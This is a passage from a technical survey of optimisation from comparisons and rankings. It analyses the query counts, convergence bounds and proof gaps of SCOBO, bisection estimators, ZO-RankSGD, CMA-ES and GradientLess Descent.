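All three policies eventually exceeded the standard reward thresholds, although the objectives are far from convex. For HalfCheetah, Cai and colleagues count about 400,000 bits of feedback for SCOBO and 3.2 million for TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. But they count each of TD3's rewards as 32 bits, so TD3 used only 100,000 rewards, a quarter of SCOBO's number of comparisons. TD3 also gets a reward after every simulated step, while each SCOBO comparison requires at least one new run of 1,000 steps, which adds up to at least roughly 400 million steps. The result is impressive for a method that uses only yes-or-no answers, but SCOBO wouldn't save simulator time.

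### When the gradient isn't sparse

Sparsity is plausible when someone has put many settings into a search without knowing which ones matter. Cai and colleagues mention the tuning of neural network training and the optimisation of simulations, where a few parameters often account for most of the effect. It is harder to justify for the 576 numbers in an image generator's starting noise, since there is no obvious reason why a person's opinion of the picture should depend on a handful of them. (A related estimator has nevertheless found a use in tuning language models, as Scheinberg and Xiong mention.)

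The sparsity condition also depends on the choice of coordinates. The function (x₁ + … + x_d)² varies along only one direction, but all d entries of its gradient are equal, so the gradient is not sparse and s = d.

If s is too small, the estimate is biased, and more answers don't remove the bias. Suppose the gradient has 500 equal entries and the optimiser sets s = 20. Any vector that satisfies the constraints has an inner product of at most √(20/500) = 0.2 with the true unit direction, so ĝ is at least 78° off however many answers the optimiser gets. A small enough step against ĝ still lowers the objective, but the convergence theorem no longer applies.

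If s is large, the estimate is safe, but the savings disappear. At s = d/2, the factor s·log(2d/s) equals its value at s = d. The settings for Reacher and HalfCheetah are at or close to this point, so the robot experiments are evidence for adding up votes rather than for exploiting sparsity. Cai and colleagues note that these problems have no obvious low-dimensional structure and that a broad range of s worked.

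### Bisection instead of sparsity

SCOBO draws its test directions at random, independently of earlier answers. In the two-dimensional example, a random fifth question would split the remaining 25° wedge only about one time in seven. An optimiser that chooses each question based on earlier answers can halve the wedge every time.

In a 2024 note, Zhang and Li extended this to d dimensions with a two-phase method that doesn't assume sparsity. Tao, Zhang and colleagues later incorporated the note into *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons*.

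1. **Find the largest component of the gradient.** One question along each axis gives the sign of every component, and flipping some axes makes them all positive. A step along axis i and back along axis j then shows which of gᵢ and gⱼ is larger, so a knockout of d − 1 questions finds the largest. Call it g₁.
2. **Find the ratio of each other component to it.** Let e₁ and eᵢ be the axis directions and test βe₁ − eᵢ, rescaled to length 1. Its inner product with g has the sign of βg₁ − gᵢ, so the answer shows whether gᵢ/g₁ is below β. Repeatedly halving the range of β pins the ratio down.

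Each ratio must be accurate to about ρ/√d to keep the total error below ρ, so the method needs on the order of d·log(d/ρ) comparisons. Halving ρ adds about one comparison per component, whereas it increases SCOBO's bound sixteenfold.

Tao and colleagues remove the d inside the logarithm. They start with a randomly rotated set of axes, ask one question along each, and flip the axes that point downhill. The sum of these d directions, rescaled to length 1, overlaps substantially with the gradient, and they use it as the new first axis. Since the first component is now a sizeable share of the whole gradient, the ratios of the other components to it are typically about 1/√d. Most searches can therefore start from a range of that width instead of −1 to 1. The total number of questions is of order d·log(1/ρ), and the method succeeds with probability at least 2/3, which repetition can raise.

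No method can do better than this order. Roughly (1/ρ)^d directions fit on the unit sphere at a spacing of ρ, and telling N possibilities apart takes at least log₂N yes-or-no answers, so any method needs roughly d log₂(1/ρ) answers or more. Scheinberg and Xiong independently prove the same lower bound and come close to it with a deterministic method.

### The count for 100 parameters

Tao and colleagues counted comparisons on the extended Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a curved valley, for d = 100. The table compares their averages with calculated counts for a judge who makes no errors. The bisection row uses their stopping rule, and the first row is for votes in random directions without a sparsity limit.

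| Way of finding the direction | Error 0.2 | Error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up random votes | about 3,900 | about 1.6 million |
| Largest component, then ratios | 1,090 | 1,486 |
| Tao and colleagues, measured | 926 | 1,321 |
| Fewest possible | about 130 | about 560 |
| Exact function values | 101 | 101 |

Choosing the questions adaptively matters far more than the rotation, which saves only 11–15% at this dimension. The measured runs were more accurate than required, with an average error of 0.0072 when the target was 0.2. At the finer target, comparisons require about 13 times as many queries as exact values, which would also give the gradient's length.

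Tao and colleagues then used their estimator to minimise the same function. After 200 steps the objective was 2.6, or 0.23 with a line search, about as good as with the exact direction. SCOBO and two other methods were still above 10, but those three used only 100 comparisons per step, while the new estimator used about 926. In 100 dimensions, 100 random votes give a direction about 50° off.

Checking a proposed direction can take fewer questions than finding one. Tao and colleagues give a randomised test that decides whether a direction is within ρ of the gradient's direction or more than 2ρ away, and the number of questions doesn't grow with d. As written, the test uses 3,516 questions, so it saves questions only when there are several hundred parameters or more.

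### From directions to a minimum

Knowing only the gradient's direction slows a whole search very little. Accelerated gradient methods, the fastest for smooth convex functions, choose steps in proportion to the gradient's length, so Zhang and Li left open whether comparison-based methods could match their speed. Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, show that they can. Each round of their method uses only comparisons to estimate the direction by bisection, search along the downhill ray, and then look for the best point in a plane through the starting point, spanned by the displacement so far and the sum of all past unit directions.

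Let R be the distance from the start to the minimum and A = LR²/ε. Up to logarithms, their method needs d√A comparisons, which matches the best methods that use exact function values when A is between 32 and d². Plain descent along estimated directions needs dA. For d = 100 and A = 1,000, their method needs about 3,200 comparisons and plain descent needs about 100,000.

### Bisection leads to close calls

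These counts hold for a judge who is always right, and majority votes extend them to one with a fixed error rate. They don't carry over to a Bradley–Terry judge. Bisection finds directions at right angles to the gradient, along which x and x + hz are almost equally good, so each search ends in questions that such a judge answers nearly at random. SCOBO's theorem has the same limitation, because its proof requires the judge's mistakes to be independent of the test direction, and they aren't when reliability depends on the gap in value between the two points. The experiments with κ = 1.5 and κ = 2 still went well.

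Chen and colleagues work out how many votes are needed from judges of this kind. Their estimator adds up votes in random directions to recover the gradient up to an unknown scale factor. With n votes, the random error in the whole gradient is about d/(2h√n), and curvature adds a systematic error proportional to h. Keeping both errors below ρ requires h of order ρ and therefore n of order d²/ρ⁴, or d²/ρ³ if the curvature of f also changes gradually. Chen and colleagues prove that no estimator can improve on these orders, even when the link function is known. Going from 100 to 200 parameters therefore quadruples the number of comparisons if the judge is unsure about close calls, whereas it only doubles the number if the answers are exact.

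## ZO-RankSGD: descending from a ranking of several candidates

In the methods described so far, the judge compares two points at a time. A person shown five images can often rank all five, and Tang and colleagues designed ZO-RankSGD (zeroth-order rank-based stochastic gradient descent) to use the full ranking. The method splits the ranking into the pairwise comparisons it implies, turns each comparison into a rough uphill direction, averages these directions, and steps the opposite way. Its convergence theorem doesn't require f to be convex.

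### One comparison gives a rough uphill direction

With two candidates, the program draws two lists ξ₁ and ξ₂, each of d independent standard normal numbers, and asks the judge to compare x + hξ₁ with x + hξ₂. Its estimate of the uphill direction is

ĝ = Sign(f(x + hξ₁) − f(x + hξ₂)) · (ξ₁ − ξ₂).

If the first candidate is worse, the sign is +1 and ĝ = ξ₁ − ξ₂. If it is better, ĝ = ξ₂ − ξ₁. Either way, ĝ points from the better candidate to the worse one, so subtracting it moves x in the direction from worse to better.

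Suppose f is linear near x, with gradient g. The worse candidate then lies further along g, so the inner product of g and ĝ is |gᵀ(ξ₁ − ξ₂)|, which averages (2/√π)‖g‖, or about 1.13‖g‖. The components of ĝ at right angles to g are as likely to be positive as negative, so they average zero. The average of ĝ therefore points exactly along g, and its length is about 1.13 however steep f is.

If f is curved, the judge's answer depends on the sign of gᵀ(ξ₁ − ξ₂) plus a curvature term, which is at most (hL/2)(‖ξ₁‖² + ‖ξ₂‖²) in size. The curvature can reverse an answer only when gᵀ(ξ₁ − ξ₂) is smaller than this, and such an answer contributes little to the average anyway. From this Tang and colleagues derive their main lemma, which holds for every L-smooth f:

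∇f(x)ᵀE[ĝ] ≥ ‖∇f(x)‖ − C_d·hL.

Here E is the average over the random draws, and C_d is a constant that depends only on the dimension. If h is small compared with the gradient, the right-hand side is positive, so ĝ points uphill on average.

Tang and colleagues prove that C_d exists but don't give its value, so a user can't determine from the lemma alone how small h must be. A cruder argument shows that C_d = 2d is large enough, because a reversed answer lowers the inner product by at most twice the curvature term, whose bound averages hLd.

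A single estimate ĝ is still inaccurate. In 100 dimensions, ĝ has a length of about 14 but a component of only about 1.13 along the gradient, so a typical ĝ is 85° away from the gradient.

### Turning a ranking into a graph

For a longer ranking, the program draws m random lists and shows the judge the candidates x + hξ₁, …, x + hξ_m. It then represents the answer as a graph with one node for each candidate and an arrow from i to j whenever the answer implies that i is better than j. If E now stands for the set of arrows and |E| for their number, the estimate is the average over all arrows:

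g̃ = (1/|E|) · Σ (ξⱼ − ξᵢ).

Suppose the judge sees five candidates and ranks the best three in the order 1, 3, 2. Candidate 1 beats the other four, candidate 3 beats 2, 4 and 5, and candidate 2 beats 4 and 5. With one arrow for each of these comparisons, there are 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 arrows. There is no arrow between 4 and 5 because the judge didn't say which is better.

In the sum over arrows, each candidate's ξ appears with a plus sign for every comparison it loses and a minus sign for every one it wins, so its weight is its losses minus its wins. The table includes invented values of ξ for a problem with two adjustable numbers, where f rises towards the east (the first coordinate).

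| Candidate | ξ | Losses | Wins | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | (−1.2, 0.5) | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 3 (second) | (−0.6, −1.0) | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 2 (third) | (0.1, 0.8) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 (unranked) | (0.9, −0.3) | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| 5 (unranked) | (0.5, 1.1) | 3 | 0 | +3 |

The estimate is thus

g̃ = (−4ξ₁ − 2ξ₃ + 0·ξ₂ + 3ξ₄ + 3ξ₅)/9 = (1.13, 0.27),

which is 13° away from due east, the true uphill direction. The program subtracts it, so ξ₁ enters the step with weight +4/9 and the two unranked candidates with −3/9 each. The new point lies towards the winner and away from the losers. With η = 0.1, x moves by (−0.11, −0.03). Heading straight for the winner would have been 23° off the steepest way down.

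In general, the candidate in place j has weight 2j − m − 1 and each unranked candidate has weight k, both divided by |E|. A full ranking of five candidates gives weights of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, each divided by ten. Ye (2025), in *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities … on Stochastic Smooth Functions*, criticises ZO-RankSGD for having to build a graph whose size grows with the square of the number of candidates. But Tang and colleagues give the formula for the weights in an appendix, and a program can use it without building the graph.

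### Why ten sorted candidates beat the best of a hundred

The number of arrows depends only on m and k:

|E| = km − (k² + k)/2.

Averaging over |E| independent comparisons would divide the variance of the estimate by |E|. The comparisons in a ranking aren't independent, however, because they share candidates. Suppose ξ₁ happens to have a large component at right angles to the gradient. Every comparison that involves candidate 1 then contains the same error, and averaging these comparisons doesn't remove it. Tang and colleagues therefore also count the ordered pairs of arrows that have a candidate in common:

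N(E) = m²k + mk² − k³ + k² − 4mk + 2k.

In the example with m = 5 and k = 3, N(E) is 48. The average squared length of the estimate then satisfies

E‖g̃‖² ≤ 2d/|E| + (N(E)/|E|²)·M₂ + M₁.

The first term is the noise that would remain if no two comparisons shared a candidate. M₂ and M₁ are both maximums over all points x. M₂ is the largest average inner product between two estimates that share one candidate, and M₁ is the largest squared length of the average estimate. Tang and colleagues show that neither exceeds 2d, and that M₁ is at most 32/π if f curves equally in every direction. In fact, M₁ is at most 4/π, or about 1.3, for every f, because ±(ξ₁ − ξ₂) can't average more than 2/√π in any direction, whatever rule sets the sign. The first two terms therefore dominate in high dimensions.

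As m grows with k fixed, the first term approaches zero, but N(E)/|E|² approaches 1/k. So if the judge names only the winner, the second term stays large however many candidates there are. The last column of the table shows how many independent comparisons would give an equally accurate direction when f is nearly linear within the search radius.

| Query | Arrows | N(E)/\|E\|² | Worth in independent comparisons |
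|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Best three of five, in order | 9 | 0.59 | 4.7 |
| All five in order | 10 | 0.60 | 5 |
| Best of ten | 9 | 0.89 | 4.1 |
| All ten in order | 45 | 0.36 | 12.3 |
| Best of a hundred | 99 | 0.99 | 10 |

Picking the best of a hundred candidates gives 99 comparisons, more than twice the 45 from sorting ten, but the winner is in every one of them. The estimate is the average ξ of the 99 losers minus the ξ of the winner. The losers' ξ nearly cancel in the average, so the step goes almost straight towards the winner and includes all of its accidental components. When the judge sorts ten candidates, no candidate has a weight above 9/45, or one fifth, and their accidental components partly cancel.

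Tang and colleagues tested this on two functions of 100 parameters with h = 0.01, and sorting ten did better than picking the best of a hundred on both. But the ratios 0.36 and 0.99 exaggerate the difference because they measure only noise. The best of a hundred random candidates is also much better than a typical one. For a nearly linear f, picking it gives an estimate with an average component of 2.53 along the gradient, compared with 1.13 for a complete ranking of any length. When this is included, sorting ten is worth about a quarter more than picking the best of a hundred. The greater advantage of sorting ten is that the judge looks at a tenth as many candidates.

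The figure of 2.53 also shows a gap in the proof. Tang and colleagues state that averaging over the arrows leaves the mean of the estimate unchanged. This is true for complete rankings, which contain every pair, but in a partial ranking every arrow involves one of the top k candidates, so the pairs are not a random sample. Their convergence theorem relies on this equality, so it needs a further argument for partial rankings, even though the difference helps when f is nearly linear.

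### Convergence to a stationary point

The theorem assumes that f is twice continuously differentiable, L-smooth and never below some value f*, and that the judge makes no errors. Write V for the bound on E‖g̃‖² above. Smoothness and the lemma together limit what happens in one round:

average change in f ≤ −η(‖∇f(x)‖ − C_d·hL) + η²LV/2.

The first part is the expected progress, and the second is the damage from noise. Adding up T rounds gives the total change in f, which can't be a fall of more than f(x₀) − f*. Rearranging gives

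E[smallest ‖∇f‖ so far] ≤ (f(x₀) − f*)/(ηT) + C_d·hL + ηLV/2.

Longer steps reduce the first term, because the search covers the distance sooner, but they increase the third. With η = 1/√(dT) and h = √d/(C_d√T), all three terms are of order √(d/T). Reaching a gradient of length ε therefore takes on the order of d/ε² rounds, so halving ε quadruples the number of rounds, and doubling the number of parameters doubles it.

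This rate doesn't contain m or k because the step size is chosen for the worst case, in which V is of order d. With the tighter limit on M₁, V is at most about 8d/m for complete rankings when m is well below d. The program can then take longer steps, and the number of rounds falls roughly in proportion to 1/m. By this bound, though, the judge still has to look at about the same total number of candidates.

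The guarantee doesn't rule out stopping at a poor local minimum, such as iced tea for the person who prefers hot tea. The bound also applies to the smallest gradient among all the points visited, which may not be the gradient at the last point. The rankings don't show which point has the smallest gradient, because they don't measure the gradient's length.

The prescribed search radius is also very small. With C_d = 2d it is 1/(2√(dT)), or 0.0005 for 100 parameters and 10,000 rounds. A person usually can't rank candidates that close together, though an error-free judge can.

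Ye also objects that the analysis gives no rate for convex functions and doesn't use the standard assumptions for objectives that vary randomly between queries. Ye's own paper gives explicit rates under such assumptions.

### Choosing the step size by ranking

The best η depends on L and on f(x₀) − f*, which a user who can't measure f doesn't know. Tang and colleagues therefore let the judge choose the step. After computing g̃, the program shows l candidates: the current point x and the points

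x − ηγg̃, x − ηγ²g̃, …, x − ηγ^(l−1)g̃,

where γ is a shrinking factor between 0 and 1. The judge picks the best one, and the search continues from there. With η = 50, γ = 0.1 and l = 5, the values used in the test of m and k, the choice is between staying put and steps of 5, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 times g̃.

Including the current point x also lets the user see whether the search is making progress. If x wins, none of the steps was an improvement, and the program can collect another ranking around x. An error-free judge never picks a point worse than x or worse than the point that any step size in the set would reach, so the theorem's bound also holds for the line search, with η replaced by any of those step sizes.

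The line search adds a second query to each round, but this query is easier because the judge only has to pick a favourite. The line search also works with any other method that estimates a direction, including SCOBO.

### Tests on functions with known values

Tang and colleagues compared the method with four others on two functions of 100 parameters, the quadratic ‖x‖² and the Rosenbrock function.

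| Method | Feedback it uses |
|---|---|
| ZO-SGD | the values of f |
| SCOBO | pairwise comparisons |
| GLD-Fast, a direct search | the best of several candidates |
| CMA-ES, an evolution strategy | rankings |

Every method had 15 candidates per round. ZO-RankSGD, ZO-SGD and SCOBO used ten to estimate a direction and five for the line search. Tang and colleagues tuned each method by grid search and averaged ten runs.

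ZO-RankSGD did about as well as ZO-SGD, even though ZO-SGD received the exact values of f. ZO-RankSGD did better than SCOBO, and all three of these methods, which estimate a direction, did better than GLD-Fast and CMA-ES. The close match with ZO-SGD is expected given the weights. If f is nearly linear within the search radius, sorting ten candidates gives a direction about as accurate as weighting nine by their exact values.

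For these tests, Tang and colleagues removed SCOBO's sparsity constraint because it made SCOBO worse on functions that depend on all their parameters. Without the constraint, SCOBO uses a plain sum of votes. Removing it was fair for these two functions and probably helped SCOBO, but the comparison therefore doesn't cover problems in which only a few parameters matter.

They repeated the experiment with 10,000 parameters and found a similar pattern. They left out CMA-ES because updating its 10,000 × 10,000 matrix took too long. ZO-RankSGD only adds up m lists of d numbers, so its computation per round grows in proportion to d.

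The poor result for CMA-ES depends on the type of problem. Pan and colleagues compared the two methods on two much smaller tasks, fitting a linear formula to measurements of aerofoil noise (6 parameters) and concrete strength (9 parameters). They measured what fraction of the initial error above the best achievable remained at the end. When they allowed at most 16 rounds of feedback, ZO-RankSGD left about a fifth as much error as CMA-ES on the first task and a third as much on the second. When they limited only the number of candidates, CMA-ES left less error than ZO-RankSGD.

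| Task | Candidates (ZO-RankSGD) | ZO-RankSGD | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerofoil noise | 489 | 0.088% left after 16 rounds | 0.0016% left after 54 rounds |
| Concrete strength | 681 | 0.61% left after 16 rounds | 0.019% left after 68 rounds |

CMA-ES used nearly the same number of candidates but spread them over more rounds, so it could adapt more often. ZO-RankSGD is therefore a better choice than CMA-ES on these tasks if each round takes a lot of time or effort, for example because a person has to come back to the screen.

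Averaging the arrows also discards some of the information in a ranking. A method by Pan and colleagues places candidates in opposite pairs and draws inferences across pairs, such as the inference that f is steeper vertically than horizontally. Under the limit of 16 rounds, it left 37% as much error as ZO-RankSGD on the aerofoil task and 65% as much on the concrete task. It needs more computing time, but removing 97% of the initial error takes only tens of milliseconds in total, which hardly matters when a person is the judge.

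### Rankings with errors

Tang and colleagues simulated normal noise in the scores, gave ZO-SGD equally noisy values, and tuned the two methods' step sizes separately. ZO-RankSGD did about as well as ZO-SGD at every noise level they tried, and did better on the Rosenbrock function.

Tang and colleagues suggest that mild noise changes the ranks less than it changes the values. Another likely reason is that ranks limit the effect of a single mistake. In ZO-SGD a candidate's weight grows with the error in its value, whereas in a ranking of ten no error can push a weight beyond 9/45. Both explanations apply to random errors that are independent across candidates. The experiment doesn't test a judge with a consistent bias, who would mislead both methods.

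### Simulated robots

The third group of tests used the MuJoCo tasks on which Cai and colleagues had tried SCOBO. The policies were linear, so each action was a weighted sum of the robot's measurements. Swimmer had 18 weights, Reacher had 24 and HalfCheetah had 108. In each query the program ran five slightly different policies, and a simulated judge sorted the five runs by total reward. Tang and colleagues used no line search. They set η equal to h and shrank both exponentially during training.

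ZO-RankSGD achieved clearly higher rewards than CMA-ES on all three robots when both methods received only rankings of five. It again performed about as well as ZO-SGD, which received the five rewards as numbers. This is evidence that the method works on objectives that are far from convex. But the judge ranked the runs by their exact rewards, so the tests don't show how well people could rank them.

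SCOBO is harder to compare with ZO-RankSGD because it uses pairwise comparisons instead of a ranking. With five points per round, SCOBO compares the current point with four others, which gives four independent comparisons. Sorting five points gives ten comparisons, but these depend on each other. Tang and colleagues predicted that ZO-RankSGD would do better than SCOBO with five points per round and might do worse than SCOBO with 11 points, which gives ten independent comparisons. Results on the three robots matched this prediction.

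The calculation for a nearly linear f puts a number on it: ten comparisons from a ranking of five are worth five independent ones, which lies between four and ten. In general, sorting m candidates is worth

3m(m − 1)/(2(m + 1))

independent comparisons, while comparing the current point with m − 1 others gives m − 1. The advantage of sorting is 25% for five candidates and 36% for ten, and it never reaches 50%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harder people find it to sort a set than to compare each item with a fixed reference. Tang and colleagues leave the best choice of m and k for human judges to future experiments. Their own trial with people, in which they ranked images from Stable Diffusion themselves, didn't measure this.

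### What the theorem leaves out about errors

The theory of Tang and colleagues covers only judges who are always right, so it does not apply to the simulations with noise. *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons* (2025) later proved convergence to a stationary point for noisy answers, but only when comparing two points at a time, not for longer rankings.

Extending the theorem to human judges would also require changing the search radius h. In the theorem, h shrinks as the number of rounds grows, which is harmless if the judge is always right. But a Bradley–Terry judge's answers become less informative as h shrinks, and a larger h lets curvature distort the estimated direction.

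Chen and colleagues calculated the effect of this compromise on the number of comparisons needed by their own gradient method for such judges. The method needs on the order of d²/ε⁶ comparisons to find a point where the slope of the win probability, which is proportional to the gradient of f, is at most ε. If the curvature of f also changes gradually, d²/ε⁵ are enough. Halving ε therefore takes 64 or 32 times as many comparisons, whereas ZO-RankSGD with an error-free judge needs only four times as many rounds, according to its theorem.

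## Evolution strategies and the query cost of using ranks alone

ZO-RankSGD uses a ranking to estimate a gradient. Evolution strategies also need only rankings, but they are decades older and were not designed around gradients. They repeat three steps:

1. Draw m candidates from a normal distribution centred on the current point x, the mean.
2. Sort them from best to worst.
3. Move the mean to a weighted average of the better ones.

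Take the five candidates from the ZO-RankSGD example, where f rises towards the east. If the strategy keeps the best two with weights 2/3 and 1/3, the mean moves by

h · [⅔(−1.2, 0.5) + ⅓(−0.6, −1.0)] = h · (−1.0, 0).

That is due west, the steepest way down, though matching it exactly is luck. The losing candidates do not affect the move, and its length depends on the search radius h instead of a separate step size.

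The best-known version is CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, which Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, explains in full. Its development continues, for example in *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026), a framework for modern variants. CMA-ES draws candidates x + hy, where y is normal with covariance matrix C, and moves the mean to

x + h(w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_k y_k).

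Here y₁ belongs to the best candidate, y₂ to the second best, and so on. The weights are positive, decrease with rank and add up to 1, and k is usually about m/2. This step therefore needs only an (m, m/2)-ranking oracle.

Hansen also allows the program to shorten the move by a constant factor, which can help when f is noisy. The program can then spread the candidates further apart without taking longer steps, which would also help a person who can't tell close candidates apart.

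### Learning the shape of a valley

At first C is the identity matrix, so candidates scatter equally in all directions. This works badly in a long, narrow valley. If f curves 100 times more across the valley than along it, the candidates should spread ten times as far along it as across it. CMA-ES learns this shape from the steps that did well. In outline, the update is

C ← (1 − c₁ − c₂)C + c₁ppᵀ + c₂(w₁y₁y₁ᵀ + … + w_k y_k y_kᵀ),

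where c₁ and c₂ are small learning rates. Adding yyᵀ widens the distribution along y, so steps like the recent successful ones become more likely. Hansen measures each y from the old mean. Measured from the new mean, the winners' steps would show only how far the winners scatter, which is less than the original spread in the downhill direction. The search would then narrow in the very direction it should go and could stall.

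The matrix yyᵀ is the same for y and −y, so it doesn't record which way a step went. The evolution path, a vector p, restores this information. It is a sum of the mean's recent moves that gives older moves less weight, so moves in a consistent direction add up and back-and-forth moves cancel.

A covariance matrix contains d(d + 1)/2 different numbers, which is 21 for the exoskeleton's six parameters and 166,176 for the 576 numbers of the image generator's starting noise. Learning them takes many candidates. Hansen sets c₂ to roughly m/(4d²), because the matrix degenerates if it changes too fast. Old information then fades over about 4d²/m rounds, or 4d² candidates for any m. That is 144 candidates for six parameters and 1.3 million for 576. Hansen considers this setting cautious for large d, but even a rate slightly beyond the limit of stability would take about 55,000 candidates for 576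 parameters. The computing time per update also grows at least in proportion to d².

### GradientLess Descent

CMA-ES uses f only to sort candidates, so, as with any comparison-only method, applying an increasing transformation to f does not change its behaviour. In *Gradientless Descent*, Golovin, Karro and colleagues (2019) tested how much this property helps, using their own ranking-based method. They minimised a quadratic function F and then −exp(−√F), which puts all points in the same order. Their method did equally well on both. A value-based method with momentum accelerated slowly on the transformed function and was then slow to stop near the minimum.

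Each round, GradientLess Descent draws one candidate at each of the radii R, R/2, R/4 and so on down to some smallest radius. Instead of averaging the candidates, it moves to the best one unless the current point is better. With radii from 10 down to about 0.01, the judge picks a favourite from 11 candidates and the current point. The user doesn't have to choose a step size because one of the radii will be about right.

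The guarantee depends on the condition number Q, usually the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, L/τ. Golovin and colleagues instead define Q as the smallest such ratio among all functions that rank points in the same order as f. For example, √‖x‖ is not convex and has no finite slope at its minimum, but ranks points in the same order as ‖x‖², so its Q is 1.

If x* is the minimum, the points at least as good as x include a whole ball that touches x and has a radius of at least ‖x − x*‖/Q. A random step of about 1/√d times that radius lands well inside the ball roughly one time in four. Each such success multiplies the excess of the best-behaved function over its minimum by at most 1 − 1/(5dQ). With high probability, the search gets within 2Q^(3/2)ε of x* after a number of candidates of order

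dQ · log²(dR/ε),

where R is the diameter of the search region. Distance is a suitable measure here because rescaling the scores doesn't move the minimum.

The method also benefits when f depends on only a few combinations of the parameters. For example, (x₁ + … + x_d)² fails SCOBO's sparsity condition, but the method treats it as one-dimensional because a normal sample is still normal when projected onto the one direction along which f changes. The factor d in the bound then becomes 1, and the full dimension appears only inside the logarithm.

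Accelerated value-based methods need on the order of d√Q evaluations instead of dQ. Golovin and colleagues prove that drawing single candidates symmetrically around the current point can't do better than dQ, up to logarithmic factors. This limit comes from the sampling scheme, not the use of ranks, since Richtárik and Mahran's comparison-based method achieves acceleration on smooth convex functions.

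In simulations with linear policies, GradientLess Descent passed the standard reward threshold for four of five MuJoCo robots. On the fifth, a two-legged walker, it reached only half the threshold.

### The best quarter and the worst quarter

Evolution strategies that average several candidates are harder to analyse. *Global linear convergence of Evolution Strategies with recombination on scaling-invariant functions* (2021) belongs to a line of work on how fast they converge, but Ye argues that nobody had given an explicit query count for methods of this type. In two papers of December 2025, Ye derives such counts for a simple one. It draws m candidates x + hξ, with ξ a list of independent standard normal numbers, and updates

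x ← x + η · (4/m) · (sum of ξ over the best quarter − sum of ξ over the worst quarter).

The middle half has no influence.

This goes downhill because, as with ZO-RankSGD, curvature hardly affects the ranking if h is small enough. The order of the candidates is then almost the order of the m standard normal numbers gᵀξ/‖g‖, where g is the gradient at x. The directions ξ in the best quarter have large negative inner products with g and those in the worst quarter have large positive ones, so the sum of the best quarter minus the sum of the worst points downhill.

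"Small enough" means h ≤ ‖g‖/(4L(d + 2 ln(1/δ))), where δ is the allowed failure probability. With 100 parameters, ‖g‖ = L and δ = 10⁻⁶, the limit on h is about 0.002.

The proof relies on a false claim that in a large sample of standard normal draws, the top quarter almost certainly lies above 2. Only 2.3% of draws exceed 2, and the top quarter starts near 0.67. Ye's lemma uses an upper bound on a probability as if it were a lower bound. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 repairs the argument, because about 40% of draws exceed 0.25, so more than a quarter of a large sample almost certainly will. The growth rates should therefore still hold, but the constants printed in the papers do not, and m has to be about eight times larger for the same reliability.

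### The bounds and a worked example

The table gives the total number of candidates, without constant factors. "Random" means that f is the average of many functions and each round ranks candidates by one of them, drawn at random. G² is an upper bound on the average squared length of the drawn function's gradient.

| Objective | Goal | Ranks only (Ye) | Function values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | f(x) − f* ≤ ε | (dL/τ) ln(1/ε) · [ln(dL/(τδ)) + ln ln(1/ε)] | (dL/τ) ln(1/ε) |
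| Not convex | average ‖∇f‖² ≤ ε | (dL/ε) ln(dL/(δε)) | dL/ε |
| Strongly convex, random | f(x) − f* ≤ ε | dLG²/(τ²ε) | the same |
| Not convex, random | average ‖∇f‖² ≤ ε | dLG²/ε² | the same |

For non-convex functions, the first paper claims in a corollary that the value found is close to the minimum, but the theorem it relies on bounds only the gradient. Because the goal is stated in terms of the squared length of the gradient, halving the length takes about four times as many candidates, much as in the theorem for ZO-RankSGD.

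Suppose d = 100, L/τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, and the aim is to reduce an initial excess of 1 to 0.01. The formula for function values gives 1,000 × 4.6, or about 4,600 evaluations. The formula for ranks multiplies this by 9.9 + 1.5, giving about 53,000 candidates in 4,600 rounds of 11 or 12. The logarithms therefore increase the count by a factor of 11 in this example, although Ye describes the two query counts as almost the same, which is true of their growth rates.

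Much of this factor comes from the proof, which needs m to be large enough for the quarters to have the properties it relies on in every round, whereas the value-based bound holds only on average. (*High-Probability Guarantees for Random Zeroth-Order (Stochastic) Gradient Descent* (2026) studies bounds that hold with high probability for value-based methods.) A direct estimate suggests a smaller gap. If f is nearly linear within the search radius and each step has the best length, 20 candidates per round remove at least 1.3% of the excess on average. The search then takes about 350 rounds, or 7,000 candidates, compared with about 280 rounds if it used the candidates' exact values.

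### Information that the ranks don't contain

The step size in Ye's theorems depends on the gradient, and in the first paper also on function values, so someone who has only rankings can't compute it. When f is the same in every round, the line search of Tang and colleagues solves this problem. The program offers a series of steps, each half as long as the one before. If the series is wide enough, one of them is within a factor of two of the step size in the theorems, so an error-free judge's choice keeps at least three quarters of the guaranteed progress.

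The gap is more serious for random objectives, such as when a different person ranks the candidates in each round. Ye makes the step proportional to the length of that person's gradient, which measures how strongly the person cares. In the example by Chen and colleagues, where the objectives to minimise are 3z and −z, steps of length 3 and 1 correctly move z down on average, but those lengths can't be inferred from rankings. Ye's conclusion that ordinal information alone is enough for optimal efficiency with random objectives therefore doesn't follow. The rates in the theorems match those of value-based methods because the step size depends on how strongly each person cares.

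All candidates in a round must also share one random draw, as when one person ranks them all without error. The problem is harder when each candidate has an independent error. For strongly convex functions, Shamir's lower bound is then on the order of d²/ε² noisy values, far more than the d/ε in Ye's bound.

### Choosing the weights

Ye's bounds get worse as the ratio between the largest and smallest weight grows, so they favour equal weights. In practice CMA-ES uses logarithmic weights, which Ye gives as ln(m + 1) − ln j for the candidate in place j. Ye attributes the mismatch to a loose step in the proof and suggests that good weights are proportional to the normal number expected at each rank. Logarithmic weights are close to this, as the best five of 20 candidates show:

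| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected normal number, relative to first place | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Logarithmic weight, relative to first place | 1 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Ye also estimates that using both the best and worst quarters makes the method almost twice as fast as using the best quarter alone. Natural evolution strategies, a related family that follows the gradient of an expected rank-based score, also give negative weights to poor candidates. CMA-ES ignores poor candidates when it moves the mean, although newer versions use them to narrow C in bad directions.

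The effect of the weights is easy to calculate when f is nearly linear and both d and m are large. The next table shows how many candidates with exact values would give as accurate a direction as 100 ranked candidates.

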